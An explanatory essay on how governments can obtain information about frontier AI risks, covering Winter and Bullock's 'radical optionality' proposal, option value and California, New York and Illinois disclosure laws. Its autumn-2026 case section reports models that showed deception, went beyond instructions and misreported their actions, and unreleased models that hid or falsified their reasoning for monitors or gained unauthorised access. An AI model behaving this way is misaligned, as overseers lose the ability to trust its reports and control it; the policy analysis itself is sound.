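# Government access to information about frontier AI risks, and how it keeps policy options open

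## What do developers know about frontier AI that governments do not?

A handful of companies, most of them in the United States, build the most capable artificial intelligence systems. They test these systems before anyone else sees them and use them internally, and much of what they learn stays inside the companies. Governments may one day have to decide whether to regulate the technology, but for now they see mostly what the companies choose to show them. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) sets out a proposal for governments to collect far more of this information soon, while putting off most decisions about what to do with it. Optionality here means the range of policies that a government could still carry out competently at a later date. The value of the proposal depends on how much developers know that governments do not, and on what that information is.

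### Models, developers and public bodies

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A frontier developer is a company that trains such models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) defines frontier models more narrowly, as highly capable models that "could pose severe risks to public safety".

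A company can't tell from either wording whether a law applies to it, so lawmakers have looked for measurable criteria. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used a compute threshold of 10^26 operations during training, or 10^23 for models that learned mainly from genetic sequences. A California bill of 2024, SB 1047, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. The governor vetoed it. Within months the cost test looked out of date, because the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the model beneath its R1 system, which was then close to the best available. Winter and Bullock take this as a reason to let an agency write the definition and keep revising it. The European Union's AI Act partly does this. It singles out "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" and leaves much of the decision about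 which models qualify to a regulator.

That regulator is the European AI Office, part of the European Commission. It also receives some of the safety documents that developers write under the Act's Code of Practice. In Britain, the AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) evaluates advanced models, sometimes before release, and exchanges results with its American counterpart. California's Office of Emergency Services receives notices of serious AI incidents under SB 53, the state's 2025 frontier AI law.

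The American counterpart began as the US AI Safety Institute, then became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and in 2026 was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. Many documents from 2026 still use "CAISI". The centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the Commerce Department. NIST's director became the centre's acting head in July, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026). The centre's staff evaluate advanced models for safety and capabilities, and they have a role in the administration's framework for testing models before deployment, according to *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (Reuters, 2026).

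However, the centre has stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular systems perform, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), and in August members of Congress began asking why. One government office may therefore know things about a model that the legislators who would have to write a law about it do not.

### What stays inside the companies

Kolt and colleagues drew up one of the earlier systematic lists of what developers could report, sorted into three groups: development and deployment, risks and harms, and mitigations. They proposed that developers share details of how they build their models only with government, but share information about dangers and safeguards with other developers and independent experts as well.

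Two years later the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, made a new list for a narrower purpose, covering automated AI research, which is the use of AI systems to build better AI systems. The table compares the two lists on the six kinds of information that matter most here.

| What developers hold | Kolt and colleagues, 2024 | Added by IFP, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities of unreleased models | Design, data and computing power of current and upcoming training runs; evidence of dangerous abilities such as deception or cyberattack | The difference in performance between internal and public models; results on very long or messy tasks |
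| Results of internal safety tests | Risk assessments from before and after deployment, including red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) | Risk management for automated research, and the steps a company takes to carry it out |
| Use of models inside the company | Fields and tasks in which a model works, with usage statistics; no separate entry for in-house use | Which research tasks staff hand to AI, and how often a person reviews the work |
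| Security of model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) | Security standards; screening of staff and customers | No new entry |
| Incidents | Concrete harms, and near misses | Incidents arising from automated research |
| How far AI research is automated | No entry | Changes in research staffing; computing power spent on experiments designed by AI and by people; rates of discovery |

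Outsiders can learn some of this by testing released models, which anyone with an account can do and independent groups do within days of release. They cannot test unreleased models this way. They also see little evidence of how developers use models in-house, and weak security around a model's weights may come to light only after a thief has copied them. Public records of AI failures leave much of this information out. The AI Incident Database, which the Partnership on AI set up, held more than 2,000 reports when Kolt and colleagues wrote, but it covered tangible harms from deployed systems and left out near misses.

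The last row of the table is the newest and probably the most important. If AI systems take over much of the research, models could improve faster, and what governments have learned about them would become outdated sooner. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of the frontier companies signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to pace automated AI development. IFP found good evidence that automation was advancing, but much thinner evidence on whether it was already speeding up progress. Anthropic's own measurements suggested that its Mythos models had started a steeper trend, while independent measurements by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. Anthropic has figures that would help an outsider decide between these two findings, on how it divides its computing power, how much of the research its models now direct,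 and how often a human steps in.

IFP judged that US federal and state law requires developers to publish very little about general capabilities, research-relevant capabilities or the automation of their own work. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to publish safety frameworks that cover models used internally, but neither requires disclosures specific to automated research.

Developers do not know everything about their models. Winter and Bullock note that a model may have abilities its developer has yet to discover, and a company's researchers can be wrong about a system they built. Governments also have intelligence on hostile states and expertise on weapons that no AI company can match. Kolt and colleagues give the example of officials who receive a report of new biological or cyber capabilities and propose further tests that the developer might not have thought of. Officials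 can propose these tests only after they receive the report.

### Two cases from autumn 2026

On September 28, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model due in October. The company had been expected to offer it in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, until researchers raised safety concerns during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). According to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026), the model could do more than the user had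 asked and then fail to accurately report what it had done.

It is reassuring that OpenAI looked for a problem, found it and cancelled the launch. The way the information came out is less reassuring, since the public learned of the failed tests from a newspaper before hearing about them from the company. Developers normally publish safety results alongside a new model, in a document called a system card. A model that is never released may never get one, so the public may know least about the systems that do worst in testing. A company can also keep using a model internally after cancelling its release.

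*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published on November 24, draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. According to these sources, both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than any they have released, and many employees no longer believe these models can be released safely. They said internal tests had shown the models to be difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control. Some of the most advanced had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Staff were arguing over whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that "Keeping a model internal doesn't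 make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back.

The sources are anonymous, and frightened employees may be more willing than others to talk to a reporter. Still, public evidence supports the central claim. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped to solve hundreds of other problems in mathematics. These results make it hard to doubt that the internal models are stronger, but they don't show how much stronger the models are at other tasks, such as breaking into computer networks. Companies also choose which achievements to announce. IFP asked for a comparison of internal and public models on every benchmark, but no American law requires either company to publish one.

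If companies kept their best systems in-house, governments would fall further behind developers in what they know about frontier AI. More testing of public products could not fix this, because regulators would be studying weaker models than the ones the companies used internally.

### Why companies stay silent

Even a developer acting in good faith has reasons to say little, so saying little is not necessarily concealment. Some of Mills's sources come close to seeing it that way, because they fear that executives will choose profits over safety.

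Competition is the most obvious reason developers withhold information. The details that would help a government judge a model, such as how the developer trained it and allocated computing power, are also what rivals most want. Winter and Bullock accept that forcing developers to disclose trade secrets would hurt innovation to some extent. Kolt and colleagues proposed that developers send commercially sensitive material only to government, and that a developer receive safety information from others only if it contributes its own. IFP thinks the worry is often overstated, because the leading American and Chinese companies probably already know most of the industry-wide technical measures. It would still have companies publish most items on its list voluntarily, and reserve legal duties for risk management, incidents, whistleblower protection and the documents that describe how a model should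 behave.

Liability also discourages companies from recording and sharing safety problems. A memo recording that a model deceived its testers is good safety practice, but if the model later injures someone, the memo is also evidence that the company knew. Lawyers therefore have good reason to want fewer such memos, shared with fewer people. A company that reports its problems also takes on a legal risk that competitors avoid by staying quiet. One possible answer is a safe harbour, a promise of reduced liability for those who meet stated conditions, such as prompt reporting. Winter and Bullock suggest a version of this for antitrust law, so that developers could exchange certain safety information without fear of prosecution for collusion.

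Sending sensitive information to a government agency also creates another place from which it can leak. A precise description of how a model finds software flaws, or of how its weights are protected, would be useful to a criminal or a foreign intelligence service. Kolt and colleagues list the capacity to protect sensitive information first among the things a government recipient needs. The companies seem to agree. When the Commerce Department proposed a reporting rule under Biden's executive order, OpenAI and Anthropic did not object to the basic idea, according to Winter and Bullock, but they stressed that officials would have to handle the reports securely. The department abandoned the rule after Trump revoked the order.

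Outsiders have difficulty telling whether a company is being discreet or evasive, which is the main argument for not leaving disclosure to the company's judgement.

### Channels for closing the gap

Transparency requirements legally require developers to publish information, typically including a safety framework, which is the developer's written policy for finding and limiting catastrophic risks. Reporting requirements make developers give information to a government agency, usually in confidence, so they can cover more sensitive material. Government tests and independent audits let someone other than the developer examine a model or check whether the developer follows its own policy. Incident reports notify an authority that a model has caused harm or escaped its limits, or that its security has failed. Some schemes also cover near misses, which are events that could have become incidents.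 Whistleblower channels let employees tell an authority about a danger, with legal protection against retaliation. Every confidential channel also needs secure processing, which means receiving, storing, analysing and sharing sensitive information without leaking it.

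## Why would better information keep policy options open?

A government could open every one of these channels and still not know what to do about frontier AI. Winter and Bullock would not see that as a failure. Their case for preparing now and regulating later rests on four assumptions:

1. There is a real chance that transformative AI will arrive within ten years. The term means AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.
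2. Nobody can say with confidence what such systems will do, what harm and good they will bring, or how society should handle them.
3. A technology this powerful, with military as well as civilian uses, will sooner or later need some government oversight.
4. Governments take years to build institutions that can provide that oversight, so they can't wait for the technology to arrive.

They conclude that governments should build up their ability to regulate now, and put off heavy regulation until they clearly need it.

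The assumption about timing looks more plausible at the end of 2026 than it did when the essay came out in April, because AI systems have since proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations. The argument also doesn't need a very strong assumption. In a shorter version of it, Bullock (2026) asks readers to grant only "some possibility" within about 15 years.

The argument probably depends more on the assumption about institutions. A government that could set up a competent agency in a month would lose little by waiting. Winter and Bullock think governments can't do this, because recruiting scarce experts, arranging secure testing and drafting flexible legal powers all take years. But if transformative AI arrives in 2028, an agency that needs five years to mature will not be ready in time. Short forecasts therefore favour whatever a government can set up fastest, and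 requiring a handful of companies to send in reports is quicker than building a new institution.

Beyond the listed claims, the conclusion assumes that preparation hinders innovation very little and that nothing terrible happens while governments are still preparing.

Winter and Bullock propose many kinds of preparation, including better pay for government experts and stronger security at AI companies, but Bullock puts whistleblower protections, reporting requirements and transparency mandates "at the top of the list". One reason is that agencies make better decisions when they know more. Another is that officials who handle routine reports now will learn how to store, analyse and share them safely. If they start during a crisis, they will have to learn while handling the companies' most sensitive secrets. Gathering information also commits a government to very little. A future administration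 can use the information to write strict rules, or to check that leaving the industry alone is still wise.

### Why regulators tend to arrive late

Scholars of technology law have long written about the pacing problem, which is that technology often changes faster than legislatures, agencies and courts can adapt. Winter and Bullock think AI makes the problem worse, partly because people are bad at taking exponential growth seriously. In their examples, epidemiologists dismissed COVID-19 in early 2020 as less prevalent than the flu, and the International Energy Agency repeatedly forecast for more than a decade that solar power's growth would level off, while the industry kept expanding by roughly 25% a year.

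These examples support the point about exponential growth, but they are odd evidence for collecting more information. The energy agency could look up how much solar capacity the world had installed. Its problem was forecasting, and more data might not have fixed it.

The best-known account of why lateness matters is in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), by the British scholar David Collingridge. Early in a technology's life, society could still control it easily but doesn't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

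A technology becomes hard to control because people come to depend on it. Companies invest in it and customers organize their lives around it, which gives both a reason to resist limits. The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* gives the example of cars, which countries began to clean up only after millions of polluting ones were on the road. Countries did eventually clean them up, which disproves the strongest reading of Collingridge, that society can never control a technology in time. Commercial flying also became very safe, and nuclear power, which Collingridge treated as the clearest case of his dilemma, has killed far fewer people than its critics expected.

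According to the article, regulators have done well with new machines that did harm in a familiar way, such as by emitting a known pollutant, and with risks from a small number of facilities where competent operators could build in several layers of protection. They have done worse with newly discovered ways of causing harm, with risks that depend on how people react to an invention, and with technologies whose abilities are broad and poorly defined. General-purpose AI seems to present all three difficulties, although parts of the problem are more familiar. For example, an AI system that breaks into a hospital's computers uses the same kinds of software flaw that human hackers do. Regulating a technology later, as governments did with cars, works only where the damage in the meantime is not sudden or permanent.

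Frontier AI is in one respect an easier case than Collingridge's. He described a period in which nobody knows enough about the harms, but with frontier AI some people know a good deal early on. OpenAI's researchers, for example, knew about the deception they found in GPT-6.1 Astra before the public heard about the model's test results. A government can get this kind of knowledge from the people who already have it, which is a strong reason to begin with reporting. This reason applies to dangers that a developer can find by testing, and much less to AI's effects on employment or politics, which a company can't measure in its own laboratory.

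Collingridge also proposed remedies, and Genus and Stirling complain that later writers mostly ignore them. One was "keeping options open", by which he meant that society should maintain a range of technologies so that it never relied on just one, and should prefer systems of many small units to systems of a few huge ones. Winter and Bullock are instead mostly concerned with what a government knows and can do. A well-informed government might still find that switching off a dangerous model would be too disruptive because hospitals, banks and its own ministries all run on it. Reporting requirements could alert officials to this growing dependence, but they wouldn't stop it.

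### Waiting in order to learn

The OECD defines quasi-option value, a term from economics, as the value of the information that a decision-maker gains by delaying an irreversible commitment. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher introduced the idea in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry developed it independently in the same year.

Suppose a government can flood a valley to build a dam worth 100. The untouched valley is equally likely to be worth 20 or 160, and scientists will know which in ten years. On average the valley is worth 90, so a government that has to decide today should build. If it can wait, it can get a dam worth 100 if the valley is worth 20, or keep the valley if it is worth 160. The average result is then 130. Waiting is worth 30 more than building now, minus whatever the country loses by going ten years without the dam's electricity.

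The 30 in the example comes entirely from what the scientists find out. If nobody studies the valley, the government will face the same choice in ten years and will have lost the electricity for nothing. Similarly, a government that declines both to regulate AI and to collect information accepts the disadvantages of delay without learning what would have justified it. This is the best argument for treating information as the centre of Winter and Bullock's proposal.

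The other feature of the example gives Winter and Bullock less support. Waiting in this case means not building the dam, and Arrow and Fisher concluded that an efficient policy would generally involve "some restriction of the activity". Their reasoning therefore favours holding back whatever can't be undone, while Winter and Bullock mainly want to hold back regulation.

There is some reason to treat regulation as irreversible. Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, so a bad AI statute could last for a long time. The OECD accepts that the costs of a policy can also be irreversible, for instance when a rule forces companies to buy equipment that has only one use. Economists similarly argue that a company may gain by delaying investment in an expensive factory. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) examines how this argument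 relates to the idea of option value in environmental economics.

But building AI can also be irreversible. Once a foreign government has copied a model's weights, nobody can take them back. So quasi-option value can't settle whether governments should delay regulation or hold back the models. That depends on which mistake would be harder to repair, and officials would need to know more about the models to judge that. In either case, the theory supports learning quickly.

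*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) applies similar reasoning to AI law, using the term "evidence dilemma" from an international scientific report on AI safety. Policymakers who act early on thin evidence may adopt measures that prove useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for stronger evidence, a sudden jump in what AI can do may leave society unprepared or make the harm impossible to prevent. Collingridge worried mainly about technology slowly becoming entrenched, whereas with AI the danger could also arrive between one model and the next.

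Bommasani and colleagues answer that policymakers can pass laws designed to produce evidence. They recommend public disclosure, access for outside researchers, and reports of harm from models already in use. They also count simulations, deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave, and the history of other industries as evidence about harm that hasn't happened yet. They point out that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do enormous damage. A government that acted only after observing harm would be too late to prevent a disaster that can happen only once.

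California adopted much of this approach in SB 53. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study of how to carry out the law, describes several risks that had recently been hypothetical as documented by November 2026 (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026). Models had found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. The study still treats SB 53 as a first step. California needs more people who can evaluate models, and it needs to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. It also has no settled response to AI that fully automates AI research. Evidence laws can also become hard to change, so the choices California makes now, such as which companies to cover, may shape how it manages these risks for years.

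### The rival approaches

Adam Thierer, a libertarian writer, defends "permissionless innovation", the view that people should be free to develop AI without asking anyone first. The government would enforce existing laws and encourage voluntary standards where new problems appear. Supporters can point to a long record of regulators doing more harm than good, and nuclear power is their best example. Regulation probably kept coal plants running by making reactors too expensive, and *Social Control of Technological Risks* cites an estimate that pollution from American coal plants killed 13,200 people in 2010 alone. But the same article gives much of the credit for nuclear safety to precautions built into the plants and their operating routines. The example therefore shows that badly judged caution can kill people, but it is weak evidence that reactors would have been safe without any precautions.

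Winter and Bullock reply with the example of nuclear weapons, which hardly anyone thinks private citizens should be free to buy. If AI becomes as important militarily, governments will intervene even if libertarians object, and an unprepared government may do it clumsily. A defender of permissionless innovation could accept all of this and still say that governments should wait to act until such systems exist. The two sides would then disagree mainly about how long a government needs to prepare.

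In its strictest form, the precautionary principle requires anyone who wants to do something risky to prove first that it is safe. The European Union uses a milder version that weighs the downsides of regulating against those of not regulating. Some scholars defend a stricter rule only for catastrophes, because even a small chance of human extinction could outweigh very large benefits. Winter and Bullock answer that powerful AI might also prevent catastrophes, such as a pandemic or a nuclear war, and that restrictions in democracies would not stop research in authoritarian states. These replies weaken the case for a ban in one country more than the case for an agreement that includes authoritarian states. Winter and Bullock reject such an agreement partly because they see no realistic chance of one soon.

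Another advantage of precaution is that a rule requiring developers to prove safety forces them to produce evidence. Drug companies run clinical trials largely because American regulators won't approve a drug without them. Regulation can therefore come first and produce the information, the reverse of the order that Winter and Bullock recommend. Their best response is that an agency still needs experts who can tell good evidence from bad. In the podcast *Scaling Laws, Radical Optionality*, Rozenshtein, Winter and Bullock (2026) discuss the danger that Europe will regulate without the expertise to enforce its rules.

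Anticipatory governance is the attempt to foresee problems and prevent them. Winter and Bullock doubt that governments can do this well, citing a 1992 American law on home taping that the personal computer soon made mostly obsolete. This is fair criticism of detailed rules based on forecasts, but many advocates of anticipation want something looser. Genus and Stirling describe a school of "responsible innovation" in which anticipation means exploring possible futures without trying to predict which will happen. By that definition, Winter and Bullock practise anticipation themselves, and they more or less admit this when they say their plan rests on a prediction that transformative AI may come and will probably have military uses.

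Bullock mentions several other proposals that are compatible with theirs: strict legal liability for AI companies, private regulators certified by the government, and rules that make a company manage its risks but let it choose how. Each would work better if the government understood the models. For example, a government that certifies private regulators must be able to recognise a bad one.

Winter and Bullock also argue that even people who want stricter rules should support these measures, because they can pass. There is some evidence that they can. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reports in *Toward a Federal Framework* that frontier AI bills in California, New York, Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts share core priorities with international approaches, and that their main elements are inspiring a possible federal bill.

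### Which policies need information?

A government needs information about frontier AI risks only for policies that have to distinguish one model, company or danger from another. Without reading any safety reports, Congress could still ban the training of frontier models or do nothing. The table lists the information officials would need for five policies.

| Policy | What officials must know to carry it out | What else they need |
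|---|---|---|
| Leave the industry alone | Nothing | Nothing new |
| Ban all frontier training | Who has enough computing power to break the ban | A new law, and inspectors |
| Restrict models with one dangerous ability | Which models have it, how well tests detect it and which safeguards work | Power to make rules, and staff who can check the tests |
| Pass a rule now that takes effect only if AI reaches a stated danger level | Whether any model has reached that level | A clear trigger in the law, and someone to measure it |
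| Limit one model in an emergency | What the model can do, where it is running and who has its weights | Emergency powers, and experts available at once |

A government also needs information to decide whether to use a policy, even a crude one. Officials who leave the industry alone or impose a ban without first examining the industry may be right, but only by luck. Information therefore widens the set of policies a government can carry out well and improves its choice among all of them.

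Winter and Bullock also claim that in an emergency, "the better informed the government is, the less heavy-handed its response" will have to be. They offer no historical evidence, but the claim is plausible. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of software flaws that the software's makers didn't know about. Suppose another company is about to release a model with the same ability. Officials who have seen the test results could ask for a delay of a few weeks while software makers repair the worst flaws. But if they first hear of the model when attacks begin, they won't know which other models can do the same thing, and may feel that they have to suspend all of them.

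The claim is too strong as a general rule, though. Information can also reveal that the risks are worse than anyone thought, and a government that learns this may act harshly where it would otherwise have done nothing. A safer claim is that an informed government is more likely to match its response to the danger. Companies could still prefer such a government. Bullock suggests that if the public suddenly demands regulation, companies may be glad that the government can target it.

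### Legal powers and staff

In the example of the second model, the officials could only ask for a delay. Winter and Bullock think releasing a model as capable as Mythos Preview without warning would probably have been legal. Officials can thus know about a danger in detail but have no power to reduce it.

SB 53 leaves California close to this position. ARI, an advocacy group that wants stronger AI rules, objects in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that the law does not require a developer that finds a catastrophic risk to mitigate it "in any way". Winter and Bullock consider limited duties sensible for now. Both views can be right, because SB 53 was a reasonable way to start collecting information but would be a poor tool in an emergency.

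Whether the government receives the information also depends on its legal power. The Biden administration based its reporting rule on the Defense Production Act, which gives the president special powers over industry for national defence. Some conservatives objected to that legal basis, and the rule ended after the change of president. A reporting requirement set by Congress in law would have been harder to end.

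Legislators can remove options too. In June 2025 Congress considered a ban on enforcing most state AI laws, initially for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. If it had passed, states might have kept learning about AI risks for a decade without being able to act on most of what they learned. Winter and Bullock opposed the ban partly for this reason. But they also decline to propose broader emergency powers for the president, because a president could abuse them. That may be wise, but it means their plan would do more to inform the American government in an emergency than to expand what it can lawfully do.

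Staff may be the scarcest of the three. Bullock lists information-gathering first among the measures to adopt now, but he and Winter call hiring "the most important factor" in building a government's capacity. Private companies can pay AI researchers many times a government salary. Britain gives its AI Security Institute roughly ten times the funding of the American centre, and Winter and Bullock think even this is far too little. A government that receives confidential reports but has no staff who can understand them is hardly better informed than before.

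Starting with information still makes sense if the reports help to train the staff, but less so if a legislature passes a reporting law, considers the problem solved and never pays for anyone to study the reports.

Even a well-staffed agency with strong powers needs political support to use them. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes research on fisheries where nobody knows exactly how many fish a fleet can safely catch. People who profit from fishing press for the most optimistic estimate, and the fleet overfishes despite laws meant to prevent it. Test results for AI models are also often ambiguous, and the companies that supply them stand to gain or lose billions of dollars depending on how officials interpret them.

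## What do developers' published safety documents tell a government?

The best-known AI developers were publishing safety documents before any American law required it. In 2025, California's legislature concluded that this voluntary reporting was too uneven for the public to rely on, and passed SB 53. New York and Illinois have since enacted laws that copy most of it. How much these laws help a government depends on what companies must write down and which models the laws cover.

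### The three state laws

All three laws use the same tests for coverage. A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. It becomes a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Most duties apply only to large frontier developers.

SB 53 is the only one of the three laws in force so far. It took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Illinois law takes effect the same day, but developers have another year before they must publish safety frameworks and hire auditors (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

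The table is based on the legal texts in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The Illinois penalties come from a summary by Carahsoft, a technology vendor.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
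|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks from January 1, 2028 |
| Safety framework | Large frontier developers describe how they approach ten topics | Same developers and topics, but "in detail" | As in California, plus a yearly independent audit |
| Report at a model's release | All frontier developers; large ones add summaries of their risk assessments | As in California | As in California, with the summaries in machine-readable form |
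| Maximum penalty (large frontier developers only) | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

*With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026) describes the differences between the two states' laws as minor but meaningful. New York's demand for detail may prove to be a meaningful one, because it gives officials a reason to reject a framework written in generalities.

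Some people who are usually wary of regulation support this approach. John Bailey compares the three laws in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from AEI, a think tank that generally favours free markets. He calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The industry also seems to be adapting. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* points to a new voluntary framework designed to match the requirements of all three states.

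### What companies have to write

A safety framework has to explain how the company decides that a model could be catastrophically dangerous, what it does in that case, and whether it asks outsiders to check. It also has to cover the security of unreleased model weights and the risks of using models inside the company, including the risk that a model evades human oversight. The company must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

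None of the laws sets a level of safety that a model must reach. Each company chooses its own thresholds, so two developers could both follow their frameworks even if one holds back a model that gives modest help with biological weapons and the other releases a similar model. In their Carnegie study of SB 53, Ziosi and colleagues write that California still has to decide, among other things, how much detail to expect from a framework.

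The release report covers a single model. A large frontier developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. It can do this in the system card it would probably have published anyway.

A frontier developer below the revenue threshold has to report much less. Its report must give the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, along with the company's website and a way to contact it. The report doesn't have to mention danger. An independent startup with billions of dollars from investors and nothing yet to sell could train the most powerful model in the world and have to publish little more than a product description. It couldn't be fined under SB 53 for failing to publish even that, because the penalties apply only to large frontier developers.

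The laws also require release reports only for models that a developer deploys. They define deployment as making a model available to someone outside the company, other than mainly to develop or evaluate it. OpenAI therefore did not have to publish a report on the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. Large developers must send the state summaries of the risks from models they use in-house, but these are confidential.

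### What publication adds to secret reporting

California's Office of Emergency Services is unlikely to employ many people who can judge a test of a model's knowledge of biological weapons. Publication helps the office because academics, rival developers and foreign governments can read the same document and point out what is wrong with it. Legislators can read it too, which matters in the United States because the federal testing centre has stopped publishing its own safety reports.

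Publication also makes a company's safety policy legally enforceable. Before SB 53, a developer that quietly abandoned its policy risked mainly embarrassment. Large frontier developers must now follow the frameworks they publish, and the state attorney general can sue if they don't. The laws also prohibit materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith.

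The law firm Akerman compares the Illinois law to American securities regulation, which requires companies to disclose facts about themselves and leaves the public to judge them. The comparison is helpful, but it makes the AI laws look more effective than they are. An investor who dislikes what a company discloses can sell the shares, but someone who reads that a model might help a terrorist make a virus can't escape the risk in a similar way, and may never have been a customer. Public disclosure of catastrophic risks reduces those risks only if somebody with influence over the company, such as a government, a large customer or its own staff, reacts to it.

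The laws punish broken promises but do little to reward precise ones, which also gives company lawyers a reason to prefer vague wording. A developer that promises to stop training at a defined level of danger may one day have to choose between stopping and breaking the law, a choice it would never face if it had promised only to "consider appropriate safeguards". The fines are small. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large, and postponing an important release could easily cost more. Bad publicity and the prospect of a lawsuit probably do more to enforce these laws than the fines do.

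### How good are the documents?

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria based on how other safety-critical industries manage risk. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A framework that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored 52%. Most frameworks did not quantify how much risk the company would accept, specify which model capabilities would make it pause development, or include a systematic way to look for unknown risks.

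These marks are low, but the comparison is demanding. Nuclear engineers can estimate the chance of a meltdown partly from decades of data on pumps and valves, while AI developers have no comparable data on models that deceive their testers. The missing pause thresholds are harder to excuse, because a company doesn't need good statistics to say in advance what would make it stop. A government deciding whether it can rely on voluntary restraint would want to know those thresholds.

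*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of disclosures and scores each developer out of 100. The average was 40, down from 58 the year before, though part of the fall may be because the researchers changed some questions and added companies. IBM, which is not usually counted among the frontier developers, scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. These transparency scores are little evidence of whether a company's models are dangerous or how well it controls them. Developers were especially secretive about their training data and how much computing power they had used.

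Both studies came out before SB 53 took effect, so they can serve as a baseline for what companies published voluntarily. If the 2027 frameworks are no more specific than those of 2025, the legal duty will probably have changed little except the penalty for breaking a promise.

### What the documents leave out

Developers can redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger public safety, national security or their own cybersecurity. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Some redactions are sensible, such as removing a model's instructions for making a dangerous virus, but readers can't check whether a given redaction is justified.

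The laws' definition of catastrophic risk leaves out more than the redactions do. It covers only a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evade its developer's or user's control, or carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. A model's cyberattack on a bank therefore seems to fall outside the definition if a criminal closely supervises it, however much money is stolen. So does a wave of small frauds that adds up to billions of dollars. Developers can discuss such dangers voluntarily, and many do discuss cyberattacks by human criminals, but a government that relied on the legal minimum could miss a threat that already exists.

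The most serious omission is anything the company chose not to test. The laws require large developers to summarise the assessments they carried out under their own frameworks, but don't specify which tests to run. If a developer never checks whether its model can sabotage safety research, its report will contain no result on sabotage, and a hurried official may take that as good news. Outside experts can sometimes spot such a gap, which is another reason to publish the reports, but they can't run the missing tests on a model that nobody outside the company can use.

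### The models below the threshold

The laws may also miss some of the models they were written for. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed on December 4 that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 had used less than 10^26 operations in training (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). He said these included some models that had advanced the frontier.

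The state laws count the computation used in every stage of training, from pretraining on huge amounts of text to reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and the training process reinforces successful attempts. They would therefore cover a model that used 7 × 10^25 operations in pretraining and another 4 × 10^25 in later stages, for a total of 1.1 × 10^26. Kaplan's figure for Claude also includes the later stages, according to a clarification by Anthropic's Sam McCandlish that *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) passed on to readers of the forum LessWrong. On that reading, Kaplan and the legislators were counting the same thing, and most of the year's Claude models are below the laws' threshold.

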